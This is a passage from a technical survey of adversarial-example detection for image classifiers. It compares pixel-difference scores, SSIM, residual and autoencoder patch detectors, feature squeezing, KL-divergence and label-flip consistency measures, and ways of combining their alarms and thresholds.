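A whole-image average can hide a large change in a small area. Suppose the detector divides an image into 16 equal blocks, and the MSE between the input and its transformed copy is 4 in fifteen of them and 400 in the last. The average MSE is 28.75, which gives a whole-image PSNR of about 33.5 dB. The last block alone has a PSNR of 22.1 dB, while each of the others has 42.1 dB.

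A PSNR of 33.5 dB need not look unusual. A clean photograph with fine texture all over might have an MSE of 30 in every block, which gives almost the same result:

| Summary | Clean, smooth image (every block 4) | Altered image (one block 400, the rest 4) | Clean, textured image (every block 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image PSNR | 42.1 dB | 33.5 dB | 33.4 dB |
| Average of the blocks' PSNRs | 42.1 dB | 40.9 dB | 33.4 dB |
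| Worst block's MSE | 4 | 400 | 30 |
| 90th percentile of block MSEs | 4 | 4 | 30 |

Only the worst block's error separates the altered image from both clean ones. Averaging the blocks' PSNRs is worse than averaging their MSEs, because the logarithm shrinks the effect of the one large error. The 90th percentile misses the change entirely, because the change is confined to fewer than a tenth of the blocks.

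That same property makes a quantile useful when clean images often contain one odd block, such as a logo or a line of small print. The worst-block score will flag those images, and it also raises more false alarms as the number of blocks grows. If one clean block in a thousand exceeds the limit and blocks behave independently, 1.6% of clean images with 16 blocks will contain such a block, compared with 63% of those with 1,000 blocks. Neighbouring blocks tend to resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller, but the limit must still be set from the worst-block scores of whole clean images, not from the scores of individual clean blocks.

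Block size involves a similar compromise, because large blocks dilute small changes and small blocks give noisy averages. The position of the grid matters too. If the altered area in the example fell across the corner where four blocks meet, each of the four would have an MSE of 103, instead of one block having an MSE of 400. Overlapping blocks avoid this but require more computation.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, measured the effect of block size directly. Their detector looks for adversarial patches, small areas of conspicuous pattern that an attacker adds to a picture. In this case the attacker plants the patches in training images, together with wrong labels, so that a model trained on them will later respond to the patch. An autoencoder rebuilds each image, and the detector averages the rebuilding error over every possible square of a given size and keeps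 the highest average. The images were 320 pixels wide. These are some of the AUROCs for one patch design on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs:

| Width of the square | Patch 10 pixels wide | 15 pixels | 25 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 pixels | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 25 pixels | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 40 pixels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

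For every patch size, detection worked best when the square was the same size as the patch. A 15-pixel patch covers only 36% of a 25-pixel square, and in that case the detector did little better than guessing. Squares that are too small hurt detection less than squares that are too large, at least for the bigger patches. The defender does not know the patch size in advance, so it would make sense to run two or three square sizes side by side, although each extra size raises the chance of a false alarm.

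Liezenga and colleagues also tried using the highest value or a high quantile within each square instead of the average, but this did not improve results overall. A checkerboard patch was the easiest to find, and a patch showing a banana with a white border was the hardest, presumably because the plain border is easy to rebuild.

### Detecting adversarial patches from the residual

A patch suits pixel-only detection because the attacker concentrates the change in one place and often makes it as strong as possible. A detector can pass the whole difference image between the input and its copy, called the residual, to a small classifier instead of reducing it to a single number. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) did this in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* for patches covering up to 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image.

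A wavelet denoiser produced the processed copy T(x) by splitting the image x into patterns of different sizes and positions and shrinking the faint ones. In a clean image, the residual R(x) = x − T(x) mostly shows edges, which tend to lie near the centre where the object is. In an attacked image, the patch stands out even against those edges. A network with only three hidden layers learned to tell the two kinds of residual apart. Its training set included clean images with slight random noise so that it would not classify all noise as an attack.

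The training attacks used PGD with budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 inside the patch. Arvinte and colleagues then tested the detector on static attacks, including much stronger ones:

| Budget inside the patch | Attacks that fooled the classifier | AUROC | Clean images flagged when the detector catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 15.9% | 0.934 | 25.8% |
| 16/255 | 25.6% | 0.982 | 6.7% |
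| 64/255 | 62.8% | 0.9995 | 0.03% |
| Unlimited | 82.2% | 0.9999 | 0.00% |

Stronger attacks are easier to catch by measuring pixel changes, while scores based on the classifier's output tend to be less effective against them. In Arvinte and colleagues' comparison, the AUROC of a detector using only the probability of the predicted class fell from 0.89 at the smallest budget to 0.46 with no limit. Residual and confidence-based detectors therefore catch different attacks.

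The residual can miss very small patches, so Arvinte and colleagues added a rule that flags any image with a logit margin below 3. They tested the combination on an attack that changes a single pixel. It caught all but two of the 300 successful attacks, whereas the residual network alone would have caught about 60% of them.

These rates are averages over patch positions, and an attacker can try many positions. Arvinte and colleagues considered an attacker who knows nothing about the detector but keeps moving the patch until the attack succeeds. The attack failed at every position for only 8% of images. Raising the required logit margin to 8 protected about half of the images, but the false-positive rate rose to 17%.

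They also tested an attacker who knows the whole system, using two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. With a penalty on the size of the change, 22.8% of attempts fooled the classifier and passed the detector, compared with 32.1% without the penalty. When the attacker could choose the best of 40 patch positions for each image, these rates rose to 72.7% and 87.8%. A patch of the size they used has 676 possible positions, so searching all of them would probably raise the rates further. The successful patches had smoother textures, which leave less in the residual.

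More recent methods keep the comparison but use a learned model to make the copy. The detector by Liezenga and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on three datasets when its squares matched the patch size. One dataset contained military vehicles, although the autoencoder was trained only on everyday photographs. The test did not include an attacker who designs the patch to be easy for the autoencoder to rebuild, and the results for the banana patch suggest that such an attacker would have some success.

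*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to protect object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene. The method lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image. The diffusion model redraws the white cells using the black ones as context, then redraws the black cells using the white ones, and the two redrawn halves form a complete copy. The method measures the colour distance between input and copy at each pixel, smooths the resulting map, and sorts the pixels into low-difference and high-difference groups with a standard clustering algorithm. It then replaces the high-difference pixels with the redrawn ones.

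This avoids setting a threshold, but the method would still need one to flag attacked images, because the algorithm finds a high-difference group in every image, even clean ones. Replacing clean pixels does little harm, since the redrawn version looks similar. On photographs of people wearing patches designed to hide them, the average precision of three object detectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.69 to 0.89. On clean photographs it rose from 0.94 to 0.95. The method takes about a third of a second per image on a data-centre graphics processor. An earlier block-based autoencoder called NutNet, which rejects blocks unlike those in ordinary images, reached 0.81 on the attacked photographs.

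*PatchBlock* (2026) looks for patches without using a processed copy. It compares each block of the image with its immediate neighbours and measures how much information their pixel values share. A patch interrupts the usual continuity between neighbouring blocks. The method is meant for small devices, where running a diffusion model would be impractical.

### SSIM in attack papers

Papers on attacks often report SSIM too, but they compare the attack image with the unaltered original to show how well the change is hidden, as *LatAtk* does for medical images. A high value means the change is hard to see. A detector in use doesn't have the original and can only compare the image it receives with the copy it makes, so the published values cannot serve as thresholds.

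Hameed and György build SSIM into the attack itself, which searches for an image that the classifier mislabels but that still has a high SSIM with the original. Against a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on nearly every image, whereas PGD succeeded on 7%. The same kind of optimisation could in principle target the SSIM between an image and its processed copy.

Some work on detection also relies on the original image. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026), on face verification, computes SSIM between the original and the patched image. This can help an investigator who has both files, but not a system that has only the uploaded image.

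Published values show how much adversarial perturbations lower SSIM. With a budget of 2/255, every attack tested in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* left SSIM above 0.985 and PSNR above 40 dB. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. A detector whose transformation restored the original perfectly would measure these same values between input and copy, but real transformations also change clean images.

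### Why small perturbations get lost in ordinary texture

The size of the problem follows from the definition of MSE. Let x be a clean photograph and δ a perturbation, and suppose the transformation removes the perturbation completely, so that T(x + δ) = T(x). Then

MSE(x + δ, T(x + δ)) = MSE(x, T(x)) + mean(δ²) + 2 · mean(δ · (x − T(x)))

The first term measures how much the transformation changes the clean photograph. The last is close to zero if the perturbation is uncorrelated with the detail that the transformation removes. In that case, the attack raises the score by about mean(δ²), which is at most 64 for a budget of 8/255 and at most 4 for 2/255. Strong attacks come close to that maximum. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 images from AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, and found that 70% of the changes were as large as the budget allowed.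 At 8/255, those changes alone make mean(δ²) at least about 45.

The increase has to stand out against the first term, which can be just as large. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) measured the MSE between clean images and their autoencoder copies, which averaged 0.00051 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00128 on ImageNet. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, those figures correspond to 33 and 83 on the 8-bit scale. A perturbation of 8/255 would then raise the average score noticeably, but one of 2/255 would hardly change it.

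The error rates depend on how much the first term varies between photographs, and it varies a great deal. A clean patch can look more suspicious than an attacked one by both MSE and SSIM. For example, if the pixels in a clean piece of striped fabric alternate between 100 and 120, smoothing it by averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours turns every 100 into 113.3 and every 120 into 106.7. The MSE is 178, and SSIM is about −0.05 because the smoothing has reversed the stripes. If an attacker has added or subtracted 8 at every pixel in a patch of flat sky, and the smoothing restores it perfectly, the MSE is only 64 and SSIM is about 0.48.

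Autoencoders have the same problem. *APRICOT* (2019), which presents a collection of photographs containing printed patches, reports that reconstruction error in 32 by 32 pixel windows picked out the patches well, but that foliage also had high errors and caused false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020) reports that reconstruction errors were larger and more variable on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers than on handwritten digits, so good results on digits, which have plain backgrounds, are a poor guide to results on photographs.

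A detector could look only at smooth regions, where SSIM is most sensitive, but camera noise in real skies would make an attack harder to spot there. The attacked sky scores 0.48 and a perfectly flat clean sky scores 1. Noise with a standard deviation of four levels would lower the clean sky's score to about 0.79 if the smoothing removed it all, and a picture taken at night may be noisier. An attacker can also leave the smooth regions alone. The attack by Wang and colleagues tends to change pixels on edges and in textures, partly because people notice changes less there.

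The difficulty remains with stronger denoisers, because they also change the image. *MANI-Pure* (2025) measured the SSIM between attacked CIFAR-10 images and their clean originals, before and after several diffusion-based methods tried to remove the attack. The SSIM was about 0.82 before processing and between 0.80 and 0.93 after, depending on the method. The worst method therefore left the images no closer to the originals than the attack had.

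Pixel comparisons can work better if the copy depends on how the classifier processes the image. *DAFAR* (2021) rebuilds the image from the classifier's internal features, much as Hendrycks and Gimpel's early detector rebuilt digits from the logits. When an attack disturbs those features, the rebuilt image can differ from the input by far more than the perturbation. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction errors for clean and adversarial images formed separate peaks, which moved further apart as the attack grew stronger. But no fixed threshold separated the two groups perfectly, and weak attacks were especially hard to separate from clean images.

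The closest direct test of SSIM without an original image comes from medical imaging. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, attacked neural networks that turn raw MRI scanner data into pictures. Tiny changes to the data made a short white line appear in the picture, often along with other false details. In one set of brain scans, the SSIM between pictures made from clean and attacked data averaged 0.68, so the damage was easy to measure when the clean picture was available.

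They then tried to detect the attack without it. They made a second picture from the same data with a classical method that uses no neural network, and compared the two pictures using PSNR, SSIM and a normalised squared error. The classical picture served as the processed copy. The scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost entirely, for both networks and for both brain and knee scans. SSIM separated them slightly better for one network on brain scans, but the overlap was still too large for a reliable threshold. Reconstructing a scan is a different task from classifying a photograph, and both pictures compared were processed versions. But the measures failed to detect the attack even though it wasn't designed to evade them.

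## Measuring how much the prediction changes: label flips and confidence drop

Comparing the classifier's predictions for a photograph and its processed copy can reveal a perturbation that is hard to see against the photograph's texture. There are several ways to measure the difference between the two predictions, and which of two images looks more suspicious can depend on the measure used.

### Comparing two predictions

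Let p be the list of class probabilities for the input, q the list for the processed copy, and c the predicted class of the input.

A label flip occurs when the copy's most probable class is not c. The result is yes or no, so a detector that checks one copy for a flip needs no threshold. With several copies, the detector can compute the share that keep the original label, which Kalita and Singh call label stability. If four of six copies keep the label, label stability is 0.67.

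The confidence drop is the probability that the original class loses:

confidence drop = p(c) − q(c)

The change in top confidence is the difference between the highest probability in p and the highest in q, even if they belong to different classes.

The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the classes:

L1(p, q) = Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The L1 distance between the predictions p and q ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they put all their probability on different classes. Any probability that one class loses goes to the other classes, so the L1 distance is always at least twice the confidence drop.

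The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities by their ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is 0 when predictions p and q are identical and has no upper limit, so a class with a tiny probability in q can dominate the result. The order of p and q also matters. Suppose p splits evenly between two classes, while q gives one of them 0.9999 and the other 0.0001. With natural logarithms, KL(p‖q) is 3.9 but KL(q‖p) is only 0.69.

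Here are three invented cases with three classes each:

| | Attacked image | Clean borderline image | Image that loses confidence without a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the input | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
| Prediction for the copy | (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
| Label flip | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change in top confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
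| Confidence drop | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| L1 distance | 1.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| KL(p‖q) | 2.42 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The attacked image looks the most stable of the three when measured by the change in top confidence, because the classifier's confidence in the new class is about as high as it was in the old one. The label flip doesn't distinguish the attacked image from the borderline one, where the two leading classes were close and a small shift reversed their order. The confidence drop, the L1 distance and the KL divergence are all largest for the attacked image and smallest for the borderline image.

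Kalita and Singh do use the change in top confidence, but they average it with label stability, which registers the flips that it misses. Their consistency score for an image with several copies is

consistency = ½ · label stability + ½ · (1 − average change in top confidence)

A high score means that the prediction is stable, so low scores are suspicious. If four of six copies keep the label and the top confidence changes by 0.10 on average, the score is about 0.78.

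Some detectors use only label flips. Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2023) noticed that networks usually still recognise a clean photograph after its patches are shuffled, whereas the label of an adversarial image tends to change. Their detector, *ShuffleDetect*, cuts the image into equal square patches, rearranges them at random several times, and flags the image if the label changes in more than a set share of the rearrangements. They tested it on ten ImageNet classifiers with eight attacks and report high detection rates with few false positives. The attacks all started from the same 100 clean photographs, a small number for measuring false positives. Even if the detector flagged none of 100 clean images, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

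Counting label flips ignores how far the prediction moved, but it requires only the predicted label, so it works with a classifier that doesn't return its probabilities.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing uses the L1 distance. Xu and colleagues presented the full version at a security conference in 2018. It works as follows:

1. The detector makes two or three processed copies of the image. For handwritten digits, it rounds the pixel values to 1 bit and applies a 2×2 median filter. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it uses rounding to 5 bits, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means.
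2. It runs the classifier on the image and on each copy.
3. It computes the L1 distance between the prediction for the image and the prediction for each copy.
4. It keeps the largest of these distances as the score.
5. It flags the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

When the detector uses the largest distance, one transformation is enough to expose an attack. This helps when the defender doesn't know what attack to expect, but it also lets a single transformation cause a false alarm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a separate threshold for each transformation might work better.

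Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images, at a value that no more than 5% of those images exceeded. The attacks still influenced the detector somewhat, because the researchers tried several combinations of transformations and reported the one that caught the most adversarial images.

Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and ran up to eleven attacks on them. The three untargeted attacks were FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The eight targeted attacks used JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and three versions of Carlini-Wagner, with two choices of target class for each of these four methods. They then added an equal number of clean images, set the threshold on half of the data and tested the detector on the other half.

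| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the L1 distance | 0.0029 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Successful attacks caught, overall | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| FGSM caught | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM caught | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner caught (range over six attacks) | 91–100% | 98–100% | 92–100% |
| AUROC | 0.994 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

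The overall detection rates depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 were forms of Carlini-Wagner, which the detector caught almost every time. It missed four in five images made with FGSM, the simplest attack in the test. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escape detection because they make larger perturbations, which mild processing cannot undo.

The threshold is higher when the transformations disturb clean images more. Digits barely change when rounded to black and white, so the threshold is only 0.0029, and a fall in confidence from 0.999 to 0.997 would raise an alarm. On CIFAR-10, the threshold is 1.14, so confidence can fall by half without raising one. That threshold would catch the attacked image in the invented example, which has an L1 distance of 1.70, but the borderline image would pass.

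A transformation that is too strong can raise the threshold so far that the detector misses almost every attack. With a 2×2 median filter alone, the CIFAR-10 threshold was 1.13 and the detector caught 83.6% of successful attacks, nearly as many as with all three transformations. With a 3×3 filter, the threshold rose to 1.94 and detection fell to 48.6%. With rounding to 1 bit, the threshold was 1.9997, almost the maximum possible distance, and the detector caught only 1.3%.

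The detection rate also falls when the operator can tolerate fewer false alarms. To compare feature squeezing with MagNet, an autoencoder-based detector, Xu and colleagues adjusted their thresholds to match MagNet's false-positive rates. On CIFAR-10, lowering the false-positive rate from 4.9% to 1.3% reduced feature squeezing's detection of successful attacks from 84.5% to 61.9%. MagNet detected 50.5% at the lower rate. On digits, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, feature squeezing detected 78.8% and MagNet 95.6%.

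Feature squeezing also detected 20% to 25% of the attack images that failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues list these separately, since counting them with the successful attacks would lower the reported detection rate.

The method proved weaker than early results suggested. The short note *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (May 2017) reported an accuracy of 98.8% on digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against the best attacks then known. Within a year, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger settings of existing attacks easily got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

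### VisionGuard and later tests of KL divergence

*VisionGuard* (Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) simplified the design to one processed copy, made by JPEG compression at quality 92. The score is the smaller of KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), which prevents one tiny probability from producing a huge score. In the example above, where one order gave 3.9 and the other 0.69, the score would be 0.69. The detector needs no training beyond choosing a threshold, and takes about 0.08 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

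Depending on the attack and its settings, the AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.998 on ImageNet, from 0.77 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.57 to 0.96 on handwritten digits. Quality 92 did better than 75 or 98 against every attack on ImageNet. Adding random noise to clean images did not noticeably raise their scores, so a slightly noisy camera should not cause many extra false alarms.

However, Kantaros and colleagues counted misclassified clean images as positives, along with the attacked images, reasoning that they too mislead the classifier. Their ImageNet classifier was 73.4% accurate, so this applied to about a quarter of the clean photographs. Misclassified photographs often have unstable predictions. An alarm on one of them would usually be a false positive, but this test counted it as a success. The AUROCs are therefore probably too high as a measure of how well the detector separates attacked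 images from clean ones. Failed attacks also counted as positives, which probably lowered the AUROCs.

Liu and colleagues later used KL divergence to compare many transformations, and their averages show why some transformations would not work at any threshold. Rounding to 4 bits produced an average divergence of 2.60 for Carlini-Wagner images and 0.06 for clean images, but only 0.03 for FGSM images and 0.01 for BIM images. On average, rounding changed the predictions for FGSM and BIM images less than those for clean images.

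A high average can also be misleading. With a median filter, the average change for BIM images was 2.01, far above the clean average of 0.16 and the threshold of 0.32, but the detector caught only 53% of them. Some of their predictions changed completely and others hardly changed, so the average describes neither group well.

### When a label can flip

Kalita and Singh prove that any label flip must meet an exact condition relating the logit margin to how much the processing changes the logits.

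Let z be the logits of the input and z′ those of the copy. Write Δ = z′ − z for the change in each logit, and ‖Δ‖ for the Euclidean length of that change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Let γ be the logit margin of the input. If the label flips, then

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the label flips from class c to class j. In the copy, class j scores at least as high as class c:

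z′ⱼ ≥ z′꜀

In the input, class c led class j by at least the margin:

z꜀ − zⱼ ≥ γ

To overturn that lead, the score of j must have risen relative to the score of c by at least γ:

γ ≤ Δⱼ − Δ꜀ ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δ꜀|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a − b)², which is never negative. Taking square roots gives

|Δⱼ| + |Δ꜀| ≤ √2 · √(Δⱼ² + Δ꜀²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

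The last step holds because ‖Δ‖ also includes the changes in all the other classes. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the transformation.

If the logits for sheep, goat and dog are 4, 2 and 1, the margin is 2, so the processing must change the logits by a length of at least 2/√2, or about 1.41, before the label can flip. Lowering "sheep" by 1 and raising "goat" by 1 is a change of exactly this length and produces a tie at 3, so the factor √2 can't be improved.

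A large change in the logits does not guarantee a flip. Adding 10 to all three logits changes the logit vector by a length of about 17, but the softmax probabilities stay the same. The inequality can only rule out a flip. If the margin is larger than √2 times the greatest change from any transformation, every copy keeps its label. Kalita and Singh also turn this into a statistical guarantee that needs only the margin of a new image.

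### Why flips on clean images mostly restate low confidence

The inequality shows that a flip depends on the margin and on how far the processing moves the logits. Running the classifier on the original image already gives the margin, so making copies can help only if how far the logits move is also informative, for instance if the logits of wrongly classified images move further than those of correctly classified images with the same margin.

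Kalita and Singh tested this on clean images, using 28 combinations of network and dataset with three runs each. They sorted each run's images into ten groups by margin and checked whether, within each group, the size of the move separated the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. The average AUROC was 0.515, hardly better than guessing, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 runs. The processing moved the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and the images whose labels flipped were mostly those with small margins before processing.

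Confidence from a single run of the classifier was better at finding mistakes on clean images than checking transformed copies. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.819 for the consistency score, and it did better in all 16. Replacing the change in top confidence in the consistency score with the confidence drop or half the L1 distance made little difference, giving averages of 0.817 and 0.828. Computing the score for six copies took 8 to 15 times as long as classifying the image once.

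Label stability was barely better than chance at finding mistakes among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, with an AUROC of 0.508. The consistency score reached 0.692 on these images, but the logit margin reached 0.773. Adding label stability to a model that already used the confidence and the margin changed the AUROC by 0.001.

A stable prediction can also be wrong, because mild processing does not correct a mistake that the network learned in training. In one experiment, Kalita and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier after removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures. It then recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but it gave 82% of their processed copies the same label it had given the originals.

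If a clean image's label flips, the detector may wrongly flag it as an attack. These results imply that such false positives will be concentrated among images the classifier was already unsure about, like the borderline image in the invented example. An operator can expect more of them on blurred or unusual photographs, for example, if the classifier has low margins there.

Copies become useful when something has distorted the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh found this with photographs that contained heavy random noise, on which the classifiers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points on average. On these photographs, the consistency score detected mistakes better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. A score based only on blurring reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes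 after blurring probably depended on it. Adversarial perturbations also distort confidence, by design.

### Static attacks on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers

Kalita and Singh predicted in advance that consistency would beat confidence on adversarial images, and then tested this on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked 500 images per run with PGD, using ten steps and no knowledge of the detector, and repeated the test three times for each network. These are the AUROCs for separating clean from attacked images:

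| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Label stability | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Consistency score | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Distance from typical features | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Feature-space drift | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. Confidence did much worse than guessing because the test treated low confidence as a sign of an attack, and PGD produces high confidence. The attack keeps increasing the classifier's error for all ten steps, even after the label changes, which drives the probability of the wrong class towards 1. Many clean photographs are unclear and get lower confidence. At a budget of 8/255, confidence was lower on the attacked image in only about 2% of random pairs of attacked and clean images.

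If the detector treated high confidence as suspicious, 0.02 would become 0.98, but 0.37 would become only 0.63. The rule would also fail against other attacks, because some attacks raise confidence and others lower it. In tests by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the average confidence was 92% on ordinary images, 95% on BIM images, 85% on FGSM images, 73% on DeepFool images and about 40% on JSMA images. An attacker can also stop altering the image as soon as the confidence looks normal.

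The inequality helps explain why the consistency score falls from 0.83 to 0.73 as the budget grows. A larger budget lets the attack build a larger margin in favour of the wrong class, so the processing has to move the logits further before the label can flip.

Feature-space drift avoids this problem by measuring the movement directly. The network summarises the image as a list of numbers, called features, just before it computes the logits. The drift is the distance between the features of the input and those of its processed copies, and it can be large even when the label and confidence stay the same. It did better than the consistency score at every budget, with the same six transformations. However, the detector needs access to the inside of the network, whereas measuring a label flip or confidence drop requires only the output.

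The "distance from typical features" in the table, or Mahalanobis score, measures how far the input's features lie from those of ordinary training images, without using processed copies. It improved as the attack grew stronger and overtook the consistency score at 8/255. Stronger attacks apparently move the features further from typical ones while making the label harder to change.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 is still far from practical. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 38% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 71%. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, so these figures are only rough. They also apply only to static attacks, since an attacker who deliberately makes the prediction stable can evade the consistency score.

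### Covering part of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, make their copies by covering part of the image. They slide a small square mask across the picture and run the classifier at each position. Their score, sliding-mask confidence entropy, measures how uncertain the classifier is on average about the masked copies:

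score = (1/n) · Σₖ ( −Σᵢ qₖᵢ · log₂ qₖᵢ )

Here n is the number of mask positions and qₖᵢ is the probability of class i with the mask at position k. The part in brackets is the entropy of one prediction. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when the classifier is certain, to 3.32, when all classes are equally likely. The default threshold is 0.1, which a prediction reaches when its confidence falls to about 0.987 and a single other class has the remaining probability.

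Unlike the other scores in this family, this one doesn't compare the copies with the original prediction. In the invented example, the attacked image's copy has probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. The label has changed, but the entropy has fallen from 0.56 to 0.48, so the classifier is slightly more certain than it was about the original. The copy of the clean borderline image has an entropy of 1.23, which makes the clean image more suspicious than the attacked one by this measure.

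The tests used CIFAR-10, a classifier with 96% accuracy and a mask of 7 by 7 pixels. Li and colleagues report the detector's accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) and recall (the detection rate). The false-positive rates below are calculated from those figures, which are consistent with a test on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | Overall accuracy | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
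|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96% | 97% | 5% |
| DeepFool | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76% | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 62.5% against BIM is weak. The detector caught 81% of BIM images only by flagging more than half of the clean ones. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and recorded the best result, which is why the false-positive rate differs so much between rows. In practice, a defender has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack is coming, so the detector would do worse on at least some of these attacks.

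Attacks that produce higher confidence are again harder to detect. In tests by Xu and colleagues, JSMA and DeepFool left the classifier relatively unsure. Covering part of such an image easily makes the classifier even less sure. BIM and PGD produce high confidence in the wrong class, and Li and colleagues found that the entropies for these attacks were close to those of clean images. A 7 by 7 mask covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the perturbation remains in every copy.

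Changing the mask size made only a modest difference. Accuracy against PGD was 71% with a 3 by 3 mask and 74.5% with a 9 by 9 mask. The number of copies can be a bigger practical problem. Moving a 7 by 7 mask one pixel at a time across an image 32 pixels wide gives 676 positions, and each needs its own run of the classifier. Larger steps would require fewer runs but could miss the parts of the image that matter most.

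Li and colleagues also compare their method with adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks by including attacked images in its training data. They report 76% for their detector against PGD and about 47% for adversarial training. These figures measure different things, because the detector only has to decide whether an image is clean or attacked, while the adversarially trained classifier has to pick the right class out of ten, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

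The quality of the classifier mattered more than the size of the mask. With a version of the network that was only 80.8% accurate, detection accuracy across ten attacks ranged from 52% to 78%, compared with 62.5% to 96% for the better version. A weaker classifier is less sure about clean images, so their entropy rises and overlaps with that of attacked images.

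## Combining the signals and setting the threshold

A detector that computes a pixel score, a confidence drop and a label flip must combine them into one decision. It can flag an image when any one signal looks suspicious, take a majority vote, add the signals up with weights, or feed them to a small trained classifier. Whichever rule it uses, the threshold determines how many clean images it flags by mistake.

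### Voting

Suppose three independent tests each flag 1% of clean images. A clean image passes all three with probability 0.99³, or 0.9703, so a detector that reacts to any single alarm flags the remaining 2.97%. A majority vote goes wrong only if at least two tests do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%, a hundred times lower. The effect on missed attacks depends on whether the tests respond to the same attacks. The table compares an attack that each test catches 80% of the time with an image-scaling attack that the pixel test catches 99% of the time. The two prediction tests start from the shrunken image, so they flag the scaling attack no more often than they flag a clean image.

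| Rule | Clean images flagged | Attack that every test can see | Attack that only the pixel test can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarms | 2.97% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 51.2% | 0.01% |

A majority vote makes sense when all the tests target the same attack. The Decamouflage detector by Kim and colleagues takes a majority vote of three methods, all of which target image-scaling attacks. If each signal covers a different attack, a majority vote discards most of the pixel score's detections, so the any-one rule is better.

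If an image is flagged whenever any one test flags it, each test needs a stricter threshold. The combined false-positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, so three tests at 0.33% each keep it below 1%. However, a label flip has no threshold to tighten. JPEG compression changed the label of a fifth of clean images for some of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kalita and Singh tested, and this rule would flag at least those images. In that case, the defender has to use a milder transformation or require flips on several copies.

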